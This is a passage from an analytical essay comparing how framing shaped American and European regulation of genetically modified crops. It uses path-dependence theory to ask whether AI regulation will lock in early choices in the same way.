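# How risk framing shaped the regulation of genetically modified crops, and whether AI regulation follows the same path

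## Product rules, process rules and the claim that framing fixes them

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered by recombinant techniques, usually by inserting a gene from another organism. The United States regulates them mainly under existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests, as the White House set out in the 1986 Coordinated Framework. Europe wrote separate laws for them, beginning with two directives in 1990. Science and technology scholars such as Sheila Jasanoff, in *In the democracies of DNA* (2005), trace such differences to how each society defined, or framed, the problem. Governments are now writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI), including the European Union's AI Act, and this raises the question of whether early ideas about AI will determine its regulation in the same way.

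To make a GM crop, a laboratory isolates a gene for the trait it wants and joins it to a promoter, a stretch of DNA that switches the gene on in plant cells. Technicians carry this package into the cells using a soil bacterium that naturally transfers DNA to plants, or on metal particles fired from a "gene gun". Neither method controls where in the genome the gene lands, so the developer grows many altered cells into whole plants, keeps the few that work and are otherwise normal, and crosses them with commercial varieties. *Rethinking gene-edited crop regulation* (Vengadesen, Abdul Aziz and Jones, 2025) contrasts this random insertion with gene editing, which changes a plant's DNA at a chosen point, often without adding a foreign gene. Two traits dominate the GM market, and many varieties carry both. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller that would normally kill them, so farmers can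 spray a field after the crop has come up. Insect-resistant crops produce a protein from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) that kills certain caterpillars and beetle larvae when they feed on the plant.

### Regulatory form and its trigger

Regulatory form means how a rule works, which is a separate matter from how strict it is. Five features describe it.

| Feature | What it settles | Two possible answers |
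|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which fact brings a thing under the rule | The technique used, or the trait produced |
| Timing | When the rule applies | Before sale, through approval, or after sale, through recalls and lawsuits |
| Burden of proof | Who has to show what | The developer shows safety, or the regulator shows danger |
| Grounds | Which reasons can justify a restriction | Harm to health and the environment only, or also ethics and livelihoods |
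| Decision-maker | Who has the last word | An expert agency, or elected politicians |

Most of the argument over GM crops has concerned what should trigger regulation. A product-based rule applies because of what the finished product is or does, whereas a process-based rule applies because of how the product was made.

Suppose two oilseed rape plants tolerate the same herbicide. A company engineered one by inserting a bacterial gene. A breeder produced the other by treating seeds with a chemical that causes random mutations, spraying the seedlings with the herbicide and breeding from the survivors, a method that regulators generally class as conventional. Under a process-based rule, the engineered plant needs an assessment, while the other can be sold like any new variety. A product-based rule treats both plants the same way. Canada comes closest to a purely product-based system. Its rules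 cover "plants with novel traits", meaning traits that are new to the local environment and could affect the plant's safety for people or nature, whatever the breeding method. Fernández Ríos, Quintana and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory challenges and global trade implications of genome editing in agriculture*, note that any herbicide-tolerant variety falls into this class, which would include both plants here. A product-based rule can therefore be stricter than a process-based one, as Canada's would be for the breeder of the mutated plant.

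The trigger for regulation also doesn't determine what the regulator assesses. A regulator may decide which plants to examine based on the technique used to make them, then examine only the finished plant, testing it for toxins and allergens. This is one reason to be wary of classifying whole legal systems as product-based or process-based, and some scholars reject the distinction altogether.

Fernández Ríos and colleagues acknowledge those critics but side with the product-based approach. They argue that risk comes from what a new trait does in the plant, regardless of how it got there, and that similar genetic changes arise in nature. This argument is strong if only harm to health and the environment counts. But according to Jasanoff, many citizens have questions that apply to all of biotechnology's products, such as what the technology is for and who will answer for it, which a safety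 review of one product at a time cannot address. For people with those questions, it makes sense for the technique to trigger regulation, because their questions are about the technique. More toxicology will not settle this disagreement, because the two sides differ over which concerns justify regulation.

### Framing, imaginaries and precaution

A framing defines what kind of problem a technology poses, and therefore which questions are relevant. Jasanoff (2003), in *Technologies of Humility*, gives the example of a policy that tests chemicals one at a time, which cannot produce knowledge about the combined exposures people actually experience. The policy therefore leaves out combined exposure even if no official decides to ignore it.

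According to Jasanoff, three countries framed biotechnology differently. American institutions treated it as a stream of products, British ones as a new and distinctive process, and German ones as a programme that tied science and technology to the state. She also notes that a single government may use two framings at once. States and companies described biotechnology as a revolution when they promoted it, and as one more small step in the long history of breeding when they discussed regulation. Both descriptions were partly true, which suggests that facts about the technique do not determine the framing.

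A sociotechnical imaginary is a broader concept. It is a shared, institutionally backed picture of the future that a technology should bring about or prevent. Jasanoff, who introduced the term with Sang-Hyun Kim in 2009, later defined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people believe science and technology can help them reach. The desirable future may exclude a technology. According to Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, for example, researchers describe a stable picture of Austria as a country free of nuclear power and GM food.

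"Institutionally stabilised" is the hardest part of the definition to meet. *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025) reviews 306 articles that use the concept and separates established imaginaries from visions that only an individual or a small group holds. Many visions never become established. In Sweden, for instance, technical experts and some policymakers came to support technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air, but the technologies did not gain wider support. Nearly all the reviewed studies concern the 2000s and 2010s, and fewer than ten examine imaginaries of the past, so this literature is better at describing imaginaries than at showing that they last.

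The precautionary principle holds that scientific uncertainty about a serious harm does not by itself justify inaction. A comparison by Vengadesen and colleagues shows that its wordings differ greatly in strength. Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on environment and development, is a weak version. It says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments may not use a lack of full certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures, but it leaves open whether they should act. The 1998 Wingspread Statement is much stronger. It calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. Some accounts of the principle also place the burden of proof on the developer.

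The weak version is compatible with almost any form of regulation. The strong version, with that addition, determines two of the five features, because it requires action before harm appears and makes the developer prove safety. Neither version determines what triggers regulation, so a legislature could apply strong precaution to every plant with a new trait, however the breeder produced it. Vengadesen and colleagues, who think that the European Union has applied the principle too stringently to gene-edited crops, complain that its conditions of use are unclear. They have a point, so the word "precaution" in a statute is a poor guide to how the statute works.

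### Lock-in

Lock-in occurs when an early choice persists because changing it has become difficult or expensive, even after the original reasons for it weaken. The idea is part of the study of path dependence. Rixen and Viola complain in *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence* that scholars use that term in many senses. Often it means little more than that history matters.

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, defines path dependence more narrowly, as a process in which each step makes a further step in the same direction more likely because it keeps getting harder to switch to a once-plausible alternative. Economists call this increasing returns. He illustrates it with an urn that contains one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. After *n* draws, of which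 *r* came up red, the chance of red on the next draw is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A red ball on the first draw raises the chance of a second from 1/2 to 2/3, and two reds in a row raise it to 3/4. Once the urn holds 100 balls, a further draw moves the share of red by less than one percentage point. The share always settles, but it may settle almost anywhere, and the first few draws, which are mostly luck, have the most influence on where.

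Pierson takes from the economist W. Brian Arthur four conditions that produce this pattern, and it is easy to imagine each of them in regulation:

- Set-up costs: an agency hires assessors and writes guidance for a legal category, and would have to do so again for a new one.
- Learning: officials and companies become skilled at the procedure they have.
- Coordination: a rule becomes more useful as seed firms, grain traders and trading partners arrange their business around it.
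- Expectations: investors back the kinds of product that they expect the rule to favour, and so acquire a reason to defend it.

He thinks politics is more prone to lock-in than markets are. A failing regulator does not lose its customers to a competitor. Politicians face the drawbacks of a reform now, while the benefits may come under their successors. Constitutions and voting rules are often designed to protect the status quo.

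Pierson also observes that people who deal with complicated matters tend to absorb information that fits their existing picture and filter out the rest, so shared understandings can be path dependent too. Jasanoff similarly writes that few policy cultures have systematic methods for revising how they first framed an issue. A rule may persist because change is expensive, or because the people in charge still consider it the proper way to proceed. In *Showing the path to path dependence*, Sarigil calls the first a utilitarian path and the second a normative one. If framing keeps rules in place, the normative path should be common.

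Mahoney's *Path dependence in historical sociology* (2000) sets a stricter standard, which *Path dependency and contingency* (2012) quotes at length. The outcome must be highly sensitive to early events, those events must be contingent, meaning that prior conditions cannot explain them, and inertia must follow. Mahoney also recognises reactive sequences, in which each event causes the next. A government that repeals its predecessor's law out of hostility to it is reacting to the past, but its decision is close to the opposite of lock-in.

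The contingent moment is often called a critical juncture. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) describes junctures as brief phases of flux between long periods of stability, in which more dramatic change is possible. *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* (Collier and Collier, 1991) adds that the change typically takes a distinct course in each country. Pierson warns against equating junctures with path dependence, since a small event at the right time can also start a path. He also doesn't think paths last forever. Change continues within bounds until something erodes or overwhelms the mechanisms that sustain the path.

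### Telling lock-in from other kinds of persistence

A rule can survive for thirty years without any lock-in. Perhaps nobody challenged it and nothing around it changed, in which case its age shows only stability. Or officials may have reopened the question several times, compared the alternatives on current evidence and chosen the same rule again for good reasons. Pierson calls this last kind of explanation, in which an institution exists because it serves a purpose, functionalist. He accepts that it may be right in a given case but asks researchers to check the history before assuming so.

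The cases differ in whether the people now in charge would adopt the rule if they were starting afresh, without the expense or disruption of switching. Nobody can observe this, but lock-in should produce three signs. First, officials would concede that the original reason for the rule has gone but keep it anyway. Second, reforms would fail because of the expense of new procedures or the disruption to trade, while few people defended the old rule on its merits. Third, countries that legislate later, with the same evidence but no older statute to protect, would choose a different rule. This third sign is suggestive at best, because late legislators also differ from early ones in other ways.

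Jasanoff's own account does not fit neatly with the idea of lock-in. She describes responses to biotechnology as embedded in "robust and coherent political cultures". If a culture that trusts markets keeps generating product-based rules, then the rules last because their cause lasts, and on Mahoney's definition the original choice was not contingent. The two explanations can be told apart when the culture changes, because a rule that depends on culture should change with it, while a locked-in rule should persist for some time.

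### The claim in three parts

The claim that framing fixes regulation bundles together three claims, each of which could be false while the others hold.

The selection claim is that an early framing selected the regulatory form. This would be in doubt if legislators had settled the form before the framing took hold, if countries with the same framing had adopted different forms, or if a rival cause, such as industry lobbying or existing statutes, explained the choice equally well without framing. The argument also risks circularity. Jasanoff treats regulatory frameworks as part of how governments and publics make sense of biotechnology, so rules help to produce framings as well as follow from them. A historian who infers the American framing from the American rules will find that they match whether or not the framing shaped the rules. Evidence of the framing has to come from earlier, separate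 sources, such as scientific reports or parliamentary debates. Even then, comparing the United States with the European Union provides only two cases with many differences between them, a problem that Pierson concedes for arguments of this type in general.

The resistance claim is that the form then persisted when evidence, government or framing changed. A quick and fairly easy change of form after new findings or an election would count against it, as would a record of officials reaffirming the rule on its merits. A change of form soon after a shift in framing would also count against it, and would support the selection claim. Pierson allows for bounded change, so a determined defender could describe any reform as bounded. The five features help to keep the claim testable. A reform that exempts some plants from a technique-based rule but keeps the technique as the trigger for the rest is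 change along the path, while one that replaces the trigger departs from it.

The transfer claim is that the same mechanism operates in AI. Some writers already use the vocabulary. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) reports that an earlier study of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany found a self-reinforcing "lock-in", in which investments create pressure for returns and promises create pressure to fulfil them. This lock-in may well exist, but it is a commitment to developing AI, which is compatible with many forms of regulation. Evidence against the transfer claim would include AI rules that governments rewrote before switching costs had built up, framings that came and went without changing the form of the rules, or a form that legislators borrowed from older product-safety law whatever they believed about AI. Resemblance between AI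 rules and crop rules would not be enough to support the claim, since different causes can produce similar statutes. Because AI rules are young, it is easier for now to find out whether the conditions for increasing returns are present than whether any rule has lasted after the reasons for it have gone.

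## How the United States came to regulate GM crops under existing laws

The first American rules on genetic engineering applied to experiments based on the technique they used. In 1973, as biologists were learning to join DNA from different organisms, some wrote to the president of the National Academy of Sciences about the possible hazards, according to the National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*. Two years later, scientists met at Asilomar in California and called for strict self-governance until they understood the broader risks. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar principles into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines set a level of physical containment for each type of experiment, and institutions that took NIH money had to comply. The guidelines covered only work with recombinant DNA, so they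 did not apply to a laboratory that altered the same microbe with radiation or chemicals.

*Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* (Wolt and Wolf, 2018) describes how NIH then relaxed the guidelines as researchers learned more about the risks. The earliest American framing treated the technique as the source of danger, but it did not determine the rules for commercial crops. Pierson's conditions for lock-in were mostly absent because the guidelines governed research and no company had yet sold a GM crop under them, so the government could easily choose a different model for products.

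### The Coordinated Framework

By the early 1980s, universities and companies wanted to test engineered organisms outdoors. NIH required its director to approve each release by an institution it funded, but the director had no power over privately funded work. In 1984 a federal court halted a University of California field test of bacteria engineered to reduce frost damage, because NIH had not properly assessed the environmental effects. Congress held hearings, which concluded, according to Wolt and Wolf, that existing statutes were adequate but would benefit from clarification.

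A White House working group formed in the spring of 1984 published a proposal that December and revised it after public comment. The revised proposal became the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986). Its contributors included NIH and three regulators: the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The Framework is a policy statement that Congress never voted on, but President Reagan approved it, and Fogelman considers his approval probably equivalent to an order to the agencies.

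The working group concluded that the laws covering products of traditional breeding were, for the most part, adequate for products of the new techniques, although certain microbes needed extra requirements. It reasoned that existing laws would protect the public sooner, and give industry more certainty, than new legislation could. The products also ranged from drugs to pesticides, which different agencies already regulated, so the group saw no obvious way to put them all under one statute. It also wanted to avoid "impeding the growth of an infant industry". The White House said more directly, in an announcement preserved by the Reagan Library, that the policy would help American companies commercialise their products and compete abroad.

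These reasons make it harder to attribute the choice of existing laws to the framing alone. An official who thought genetic engineering uniquely dangerous might still have preferred existing laws because they were quicker to apply. But the working group's members assumed in their question that products were the right thing to compare, which left little room to ask whether the technology as a whole needed public consent.

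The Framework's account of the science supported this approach. It called the new methods "an extension of traditional manipulations" that could produce similar or identical products, and added in the same sentence that they were more precise and so promised "exciting innovation and new areas of commercial opportunity". Jasanoff singles out this sentence for presenting the technology as "at once familiar and revolutionary". In her account, university biologists and companies already agreed that genetic modification deserved no special regulatory concern. The emphasis on precision then prevailed over arguments about unknown effects, which might have justified a new law.

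The Framework divided responsibility among the agencies mainly by a product's intended use. FDA took food and drugs, EPA took microbial pesticides, and USDA took plants and anything that might harm them. EPA later extended its pesticide rules to plants that produce their own insecticide, such as Bt maize. A Bt maize variety can therefore pass through all three agencies. USDA considers whether it could harm other plants, EPA examines the insecticidal protein, and FDA handles its use as food.

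### The three agencies' rules

USDA took its authority from the Plant Quarantine Act of 1912 and the Federal Plant Pest Act of 1957, which let it control organisms that injure plants. Both laws predate genetic engineering. To regulate engineered maize under them, USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) had to treat the maize as a possible plant pest.

APHIS's 1987 regulation, 7 CFR part 340, covers GM plants through a category called the "regulated article". A plant falls into this category if someone has altered it with recombinant DNA and a plant pest donated the DNA, received it, or carried it across. Unclassified organisms count as well, and the head of APHIS can add any other engineered organism if there is reason to believe it is a plant pest. The list of pest groups includes all plant viruses and the genus *Agrobacterium*, the soil bacteria that laboratories use to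 carry genes into plants. APHIS's *Movement of Certain Genetically Engineered Organisms* (2025) reprints these definitions, which are in force again because a federal court struck down the SECURE rule, which had replaced them in 2020.

The definition covered most early GM crops because the standard laboratory tools came from plant pathogens. Parrott (2018) lists several, including a promoter from the cauliflower mosaic virus and a terminator, the stretch of DNA that marks where a gene ends, from *Agrobacterium*. Adding any of them legally made the whole plant a suspected pest. This is hard to defend biologically. The Framework's science committee had exempted promoters and terminators from its definitions because they do not code for any new substance. APHIS wrote a similar exemption into part 340, but only for microorganisms, so the rule still applied to a plant with a viral promoter.

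At first, anyone who wanted to ship a regulated article or plant it outdoors needed a permit. In 1993 APHIS streamlined the rules for field trials. APHIS's *Genetically Engineered Organisms and Products* (1997) then allowed developers to introduce most regulated plants through notification, a simpler procedure with preset standards. To sell seed without these controls, a developer petitions for "nonregulated status". USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) confirms that the developer must show that the plant poses no plant pest risk. Calgene's engineered tomato, sold under the brand name MacGregor's, was the first crop to win general release, in 1992. Earp notes that USDA granted the release through an interpretive ruling.

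When a plant makes its own pesticide, EPA regulates that substance under the federal pesticide law and leaves the plant itself to USDA. EPA issued final rules in 2001 for these substances, which it calls plant-incorporated protectants. They include Bt proteins and the viral coat proteins that make some crops resistant to disease. EPA asks for data on the parent plant, the inserted genes and the effects on other species. Its scientific advisers have examined whether Bt maize affects monarch butterflies and whether one Bt protein, Cry9C, could cause allergies. For herbicide-tolerant crops, EPA evaluates exposure to the herbicide sprayed on them.

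Many conventional plants also defend themselves with toxic substances, and breeders often strengthen these defences by crossing a crop with a resistant relative. EPA exempted these conventionally bred plants. Its rules, reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, exclude recombinant DNA, cell fusion and other ways of inserting extracted genetic material from the definition of conventional breeding. Whether EPA reviews a pest-resistant plant therefore depends on the technique used to develop it, even though the review itself concerns the substance.

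The FDA came closest to a product-based rule. Its 1992 policy on foods from new plant varieties said that engineered foods were substantially equivalent to foods already on sale. To test for substantial equivalence, the developer compares the nutrients, natural toxins and allergens in the new food with those in its conventional counterpart. If they match, regulators treat the new food like the old one. Formal review before sale is necessary only if the food itself has characteristics that raise a safety question, such as a substance new to the food supply, a higher level of a natural toxin, or an allergen where a consumer would not expect it.

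Developers can consult FDA about a new crop before selling it, but no rule requires them to. In 2001 FDA proposed requiring a safety assessment before sale, but Wolt and Wolf report that it never acted on the proposal. Developers whose food resembles an existing one therefore face a light legal burden, though a company with a valuable seed brand has its own reasons to consult.

### One trait, four routes

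Breeders can produce herbicide tolerance in several ways, so it shows how USDA's trigger works. If *Agrobacterium* carries the gene into the plant, APHIS can regulate the resulting plant. According to Parrott, this holds even if no pathogen DNA ends up in the plant, because the bacterium is a plant pest.

The lawn-care company Scotts Miracle-Gro took another route. ISAAA's *Kentucky Bluegrass* (2011) reports that the company engineered Kentucky bluegrass to survive the weedkiller glyphosate, using a gene from thale cress, a small weed widely used in laboratories. In a letter about a second bluegrass made by the same method, Scotts said it had fired purified DNA into the cells with a gene gun and had not used *Agrobacterium* or any other plant pest. APHIS's *Scotts Miracle-Gro Co.; Regulatory Status of Kentucky Bluegrass* (2011) confirmed that the first grass was not a regulated article. In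 another notice the same day, APHIS took up the separate legal question of whether that grass might become a weed.

Scotts and Monsanto also used a gene gun to make a glyphosate-tolerant creeping bentgrass. APHIS regulated that plant because parts of the inserted DNA came from listed plant pests, so using a gene gun was not enough on its own to exempt a plant from regulation.

A breeder who finds a herbicide-tolerant plant among natural mutants uses no recombinant DNA, so part 340 does not apply. *Clearfield* crops are a commercial example. Their breeders obtained tolerance from natural mutants, induced mutations or tissue culture. *Product, not process!*, an imagined conversation among specialists, complains that these crops avoided the barriers an engineered equivalent would have faced.

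| How the plant became tolerant | Recombinant DNA | Plant pest involved | Under part 340 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agrobacterium* carried the gene in | Yes | Yes, as carrier | Regulated |
| Gene gun, some DNA from plant pests (bentgrass) | Yes | Yes, as donor | Regulated |
| Gene gun, no DNA from plant pests (bluegrass) | Yes | No | Not regulated |
| Spontaneous mutation | No | No | Not regulated |

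Farmers and neighbours would have much the same questions about all four plants, such as whether the tolerance will spread to weeds and how much more herbicide people will spray. Part 340 does not sort the plants by those questions. It treats the bentgrass and the bluegrass differently because of where some of the DNA came from, even though they have the same trait and were both made with a gene gun. The source of the DNA mattered because USDA was working with a law about plant pests. An agency writing rules under a new statute would have had little reason to choose this trigger.

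### Whether the system is product-based

Americans often describe their system as product-based, in contrast to Europe's. The legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens call it a hybrid, and the agencies' rules support them. FDA looks at the food, while USDA and EPA use the technique to decide which plants to examine. Wolt and Wolf maintain that American regulation has mostly focused on the product, but they are describing what the agencies assess, while Marchant and Stevens are describing what triggers an assessment.

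Miller and Kershen's *Give Genetic Engineering Some Breathing Room* (2015) argues that the White House rejected technique-based regulation in 1986 and again in 1992, but that USDA and EPA then singled out recombinant DNA anyway. It praises FDA's food policy as the scientific alternative. Henry Miller founded FDA's Office of Biotechnology, so he is partly praising his own former agency. But the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (2026) also finds that how a product is made often triggers review, and calls this a departure from the Framework's original premise.

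The inconsistency dates from the Framework itself. The 1986 text, which Reagan approved, described products as the proper object of regulation but singled some out by the technique used to make them. In it, officials described "regulated articles" as genetically engineered organisms with material from a plant pest, and required a permit for them. The science committee's definition of a "new organism" likewise covered deliberate combinations of genes from different genera.

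A likely reason, given by Wolt and Wolf, is that officials worried a rule based on traits would also cover crops bred by classical mutagenesis, which had never needed review. Canada accepted that consequence. The American agencies wanted to leave conventional breeders alone, and if engineered and conventional products can be identical, only the technique distinguishes them. David Kingsbury of the National Science Foundation, who chaired the science committee, saw the same difficulty. He told Fox, in *U.S. Agencies Seek Balance In Biotechnology Rules*, that regulators were starting to examine things that had gone on for a long time, and that "we have opened up a complex regulatory world that need not have been."

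Jennifer Kuzma, a scholar of biotechnology policy, writes in *Reboot the debate on genetic engineering* (2016) that framing the debate as product versus process is "neither logical nor scientific". She argues that people who favor one or the other are really expressing a view about how much regulation they want. Miller and Kershen fit this description fairly well, because most of their article concerns cost and delay. But the distinction is still useful if it refers only to what triggers regulation, as the two Scotts grasses show. Knowing which fact brings a plant under a rule lets a developer predict whether the plant will be regulated, and even design around the rule.

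In 2016 Congress passed a labeling law that depends more openly on the technique used. FDA had resisted mandatory labels on engineered food because it did not consider the production method material information. The National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard requires disclosure if a food contains genetic material modified by recombinant DNA techniques in the laboratory, unless the change could have been produced by conventional breeding or occurs in nature. The law left the safety rules unchanged. It suggests that many Americans cared how their food was made, even though the agencies had treated the production method as irrelevant to safety.

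### Adoption and cost

Farmers adopted GM crops quickly. In 2000, about five years after the first commercial plantings, the United States had almost 75 per cent of the world's GM acreage, according to figures Jasanoff cites. The 2021 review *Global Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops Amid the Gene Edited Crop Boom* reports a world total of around 190 million hectares in 26 countries. Five industrial countries, including the United States, grew about 46 per cent of that, so the American share had fallen well below its 2000 level as Brazil, Argentina and India planted more.

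Miller and Kershen report that large commodity crops such as maize, soya and cotton make up more than 99 per cent of the GM crops under cultivation. They blame regulation for the scarcity of engineered fruit and vegetables, and cite an average cost of $136 million to bring a new trait to market between 2008 and 2012. That figure includes discovery and development as well as regulatory approval, so it doesn't show how much regulation added. A small market for a given vegetable would also discourage investment, however light the regulation.

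They report that USDA reviews took six months on average in the 1990s and more than three years by the time they wrote. Between 2010 and mid-2013 the average was 1,210 days, compared with 771 days in Canada and 372 in Brazil. The basic trigger in part 340 had not changed since 1987, so the extra time must have come from how the agency applied its rules and from outside pressures, including lawsuits.

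### The five features of the American system

The agencies differ enough that a single answer for each feature would mislead.

| Feature | USDA, part 340 | EPA, pesticidal plants | FDA, food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Recombinant DNA plus a link to a plant pest | A pesticidal substance, unless conventional breeding produced it | Characteristics of the food |
| Timing | Before field trials and unrestricted sale | Before field trials and sale | Before sale only if the food raises a safety question |
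| Burden of proof | Developer shows no plant pest risk | Developer supplies safety data | Light, unless the food differs from existing ones |
| Grounds | Harm to plants | Health and the environment | Food safety |
| Decision-maker | Expert agency | Expert agency | Expert agency |

Who bears the burden of proof depends on whether a plant is already regulated. Wolt and Wolf quote a description of the Framework as a minimalist approach "requiring burden of proof that regulation is warranted", which places the burden on whoever wants to regulate a type of product. Once USDA or EPA has brought a plant under its rules, the developer bears the burden. A company with a glyphosate-tolerant grass therefore had to prove a great deal if the plant counted as a regulated article, and nothing if it did not.

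The grounds for regulation are narrow. When the White House updated the Framework in 1992, it told agencies to address risks that were "real and significant rather than hypothetical or remote". Critics cited by Wolt and Wolf object that this leaves citizens few chances to debate whether a risk is acceptable in its wider social context. The National Environmental Policy Act partly makes up for this. It requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions, along with related economic and social effects, and opponents can sue if the study is inadequate.

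Opponents of glyphosate-tolerant alfalfa used that route from 2007, citing the economic consequences for other growers and for export markets, and the case reached the Supreme Court. USDA had to prepare a full environmental impact statement, which drew 135,000 public comments, and then deregulated the crop completely in 2011. The Act requires an agency to disclose the effects of a decision but doesn't dictate the decision itself. The growers' economic objections could therefore delay the alfalfa, but they gave USDA no power to refuse it under a law about plant pests.

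## How the European Union came to regulate GM crops as a separate category

Denmark passed the first national law written specifically for gene technology in 1986, the year of the American Coordinated Framework. The Danish law banned the release of engineered organisms unless the environment minister allowed an exception. In West Germany, a court in Hesse stopped the chemical company Hoechst in 1989 from making insulin with engineered bacteria. The judges held that Hoechst had to wait for a statute that expressly permitted such a factory, whereas the White House working group had assumed that companies could use a new technique under existing laws. Parliament responded to the ruling by passing a Gene Technology Act in 1990.

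Under separate national laws, a seed that was legal in one country might be illegal in the next. This was awkward for the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union (EU), which was trying to build a single market. On 23 April 1990 the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, adopted two directives, laws that each country must write into its own legislation. One, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Directive 1990/219*, required anyone using engineered microorganisms in a laboratory or factory for the first time to notify the authorities, and to get official consent for high-risk work. The other, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990), covered field trials and the sale of seed, so it was the one that mattered for crops.

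### A definition by technique

The release directive defined a genetically modified organism as one whose genetic material had been altered in a way that does not occur through mating or natural recombination. In most cases, lists of techniques determined whether an organism met this definition.

| Technique | Treatment in the 1990 directive |
|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA carried in by a vector | Covered |
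| Direct introduction of heritable material prepared outside the organism | Covered |
| Cell fusion by methods that do not occur naturally | Covered, except for plant cells if traditional breeding could produce the same organism |
| Mutagenesis (causing mutations with radiation or chemicals) | Genetic modification, but exempt |
| In vitro fertilisation, natural gene transfer between microbes, multiplying a plant's sets of chromosomes | Not genetic modification |

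The first two rows cover both standard ways to make a GM crop, whether or not the DNA comes from a plant pest. The Scotts bluegrass that fell outside USDA's rules would therefore have needed consent in Europe.

The Council classed mutagenesis as a technique of genetic modification but exempted it, provided that the breeder did not start from a GM plant. The reason given in the preamble is that certain techniques had been in conventional use in a number of applications and had "a long safety record". Decades of use without a known disaster are some evidence that mutation breeding is safe in general, but little evidence about any particular new mutant. Because the exemption depended on the method, a breeder could induce a trait that no crop had ever had and still qualify, while an engineer who inserted a familiar trait could not. The wording became important again in 2018, when the EU's highest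 court had to decide whether the exemption extended to gene editing.

By the same logic, engineered crops should have become exempt once they had a long record. The directive moved slightly in that direction by letting a national authority ask for simplified procedures if it thought it had enough experience with certain organisms. These procedures applied only to field trials, and the organisms still needed consent.

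The exemption for cell fusion depends instead on whether traditional breeding could have produced the final organism. Applying this kind of test to recombinant DNA would have brought European law much closer to the American theory. The legislators evidently knew of this option but used it only for cell fusion.

The preamble gives several reasons for having a law: living organisms can reproduce and cross frontiers, their effects on the environment may be irreversible, and differing national rules could distort competition. The directive was also meant to ensure the safe development of industrial products, so the drafters were not trying to stop the industry. The worry about irreversible spread explains why they required approval before release, but not why they regulated organisms according to the technique used to make them, since a mutant or an imported weed can also reproduce and cross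 a frontier. The need for a single market explains why the law was European, but a European law based on traits would have served the market equally well. The definition makes most sense if the drafters already regarded genetic engineering as a distinct source of uncertainty.

The 1990 text required approval before any release, and authorities could consent only once they were satisfied that the release would be safe. The strong version of the precautionary principle requires both, though the text never mentions the principle and refers instead to "preventive action".

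### From the first approvals to the halt

A company that wanted to sell a GM seed sent a dossier to the authority of the country where it planned to sell the seed first. The authority had 90 days to reject it or forward it to the European Commission, the Community's executive, with a favourable opinion. The Commission passed it to the other member states, which had 60 days to object, with reasons. If none objected, the first country gave its consent and the seed could be sold throughout the Community.

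After an objection, the decision moved to a committee of national representatives, who voted by qualified majority, which gave larger countries more votes. If the committee did not support the Commission's draft, the matter went to the Council. If the Council failed to act within three months, the rules required the Commission to adopt its own proposal.

Once a product had consent, no country could block it on grounds the directive covered, except under a safeguard clause. This clause allowed a government with "justifiable reasons" to think the product dangerous to ban it provisionally while the Community reviewed the matter.

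The procedure produced approvals for a few years. In April 1996 the EU authorised imports of Monsanto's herbicide-tolerant soya beans, without requiring traders to label them or keep them apart from other beans. *Adjudicating the GM Food Wars* (Winickoff, Jasanoff and colleagues, 2005) reports that opposition began almost at once. Organisations of European retailers and consumer co-operatives called for labels and for segregation at the source. By 1998 public opposition was growing across Europe, and after that year the EU approved nothing new until 2004.

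Member governments brought about this halt by political declaration, not by law. At a meeting of environment ministers in June 1999, France, Denmark, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new authorisations until the EU had revised the 1990 directive and legislated on labelling and traceability. Seven of the other ten member governments, including Germany, Spain and Sweden, promised a "thoroughly precautionary approach".

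The five member states that promised to block approvals held 30 of the 87 weighted votes, and a proposal needed 62, so they could prevent a qualified majority. But under the 1990 directive they could not prevent an approval indefinitely if the Commission insisted on one. The halt lasted because the Commission did not insist, so practice under the directive reversed without a change in the law. In the trade case that followed, the United States listed eighteen pending products, nine of which had stalled at the Commission despite favourable initial assessments and positive opinions from the EU's scientific committee on plants.

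### The laws of 2001 and 2003

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) repealed the 1990 directive and still governs the release of GM crops. It kept the definition by technique and the exemption for mutagenesis. According to Winickoff and colleagues, it added indirect effects to the risk assessment, required monitoring after a product reached the market, and limited approvals to ten years. It also names the precautionary principle, which the 1990 directive did not.

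The European Parliament and Council then adopted two regulations in September 2003. Unlike directives, regulations apply in every member state without national legislation. *Regulation (EC) No 1829/2003* set up an authorisation procedure for GM food and feed. Regulation 1830/2003 required companies to keep records so that GM products could be traced along the supply chain. Risk assessment went to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which the EU had created in 2002 after mad cow disease damaged public trust in food regulators.

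Together the regulations extended the process-based trigger from the living plant to products made from it. Refined oil from GM soya may contain no foreign DNA or protein and be chemically identical to ordinary soya oil, but it still needs a label in the EU. The later American disclosure law applies only if the food contains modified genetic material. People who want to know how their food was produced have reason to prefer the European rule, but it is much harder to defend as a safety measure for the oil.

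The EU also wrote considerations other than safety into its rules. When the Commission drafts a decision on GM food, it may consider "other legitimate factors" besides EFSA's opinion. The chapter *Agricultural Biotechnology*, which compares the American and European rules, notes that labels must mention characteristics that may raise ethical or religious concerns.

### One application, thirteen years

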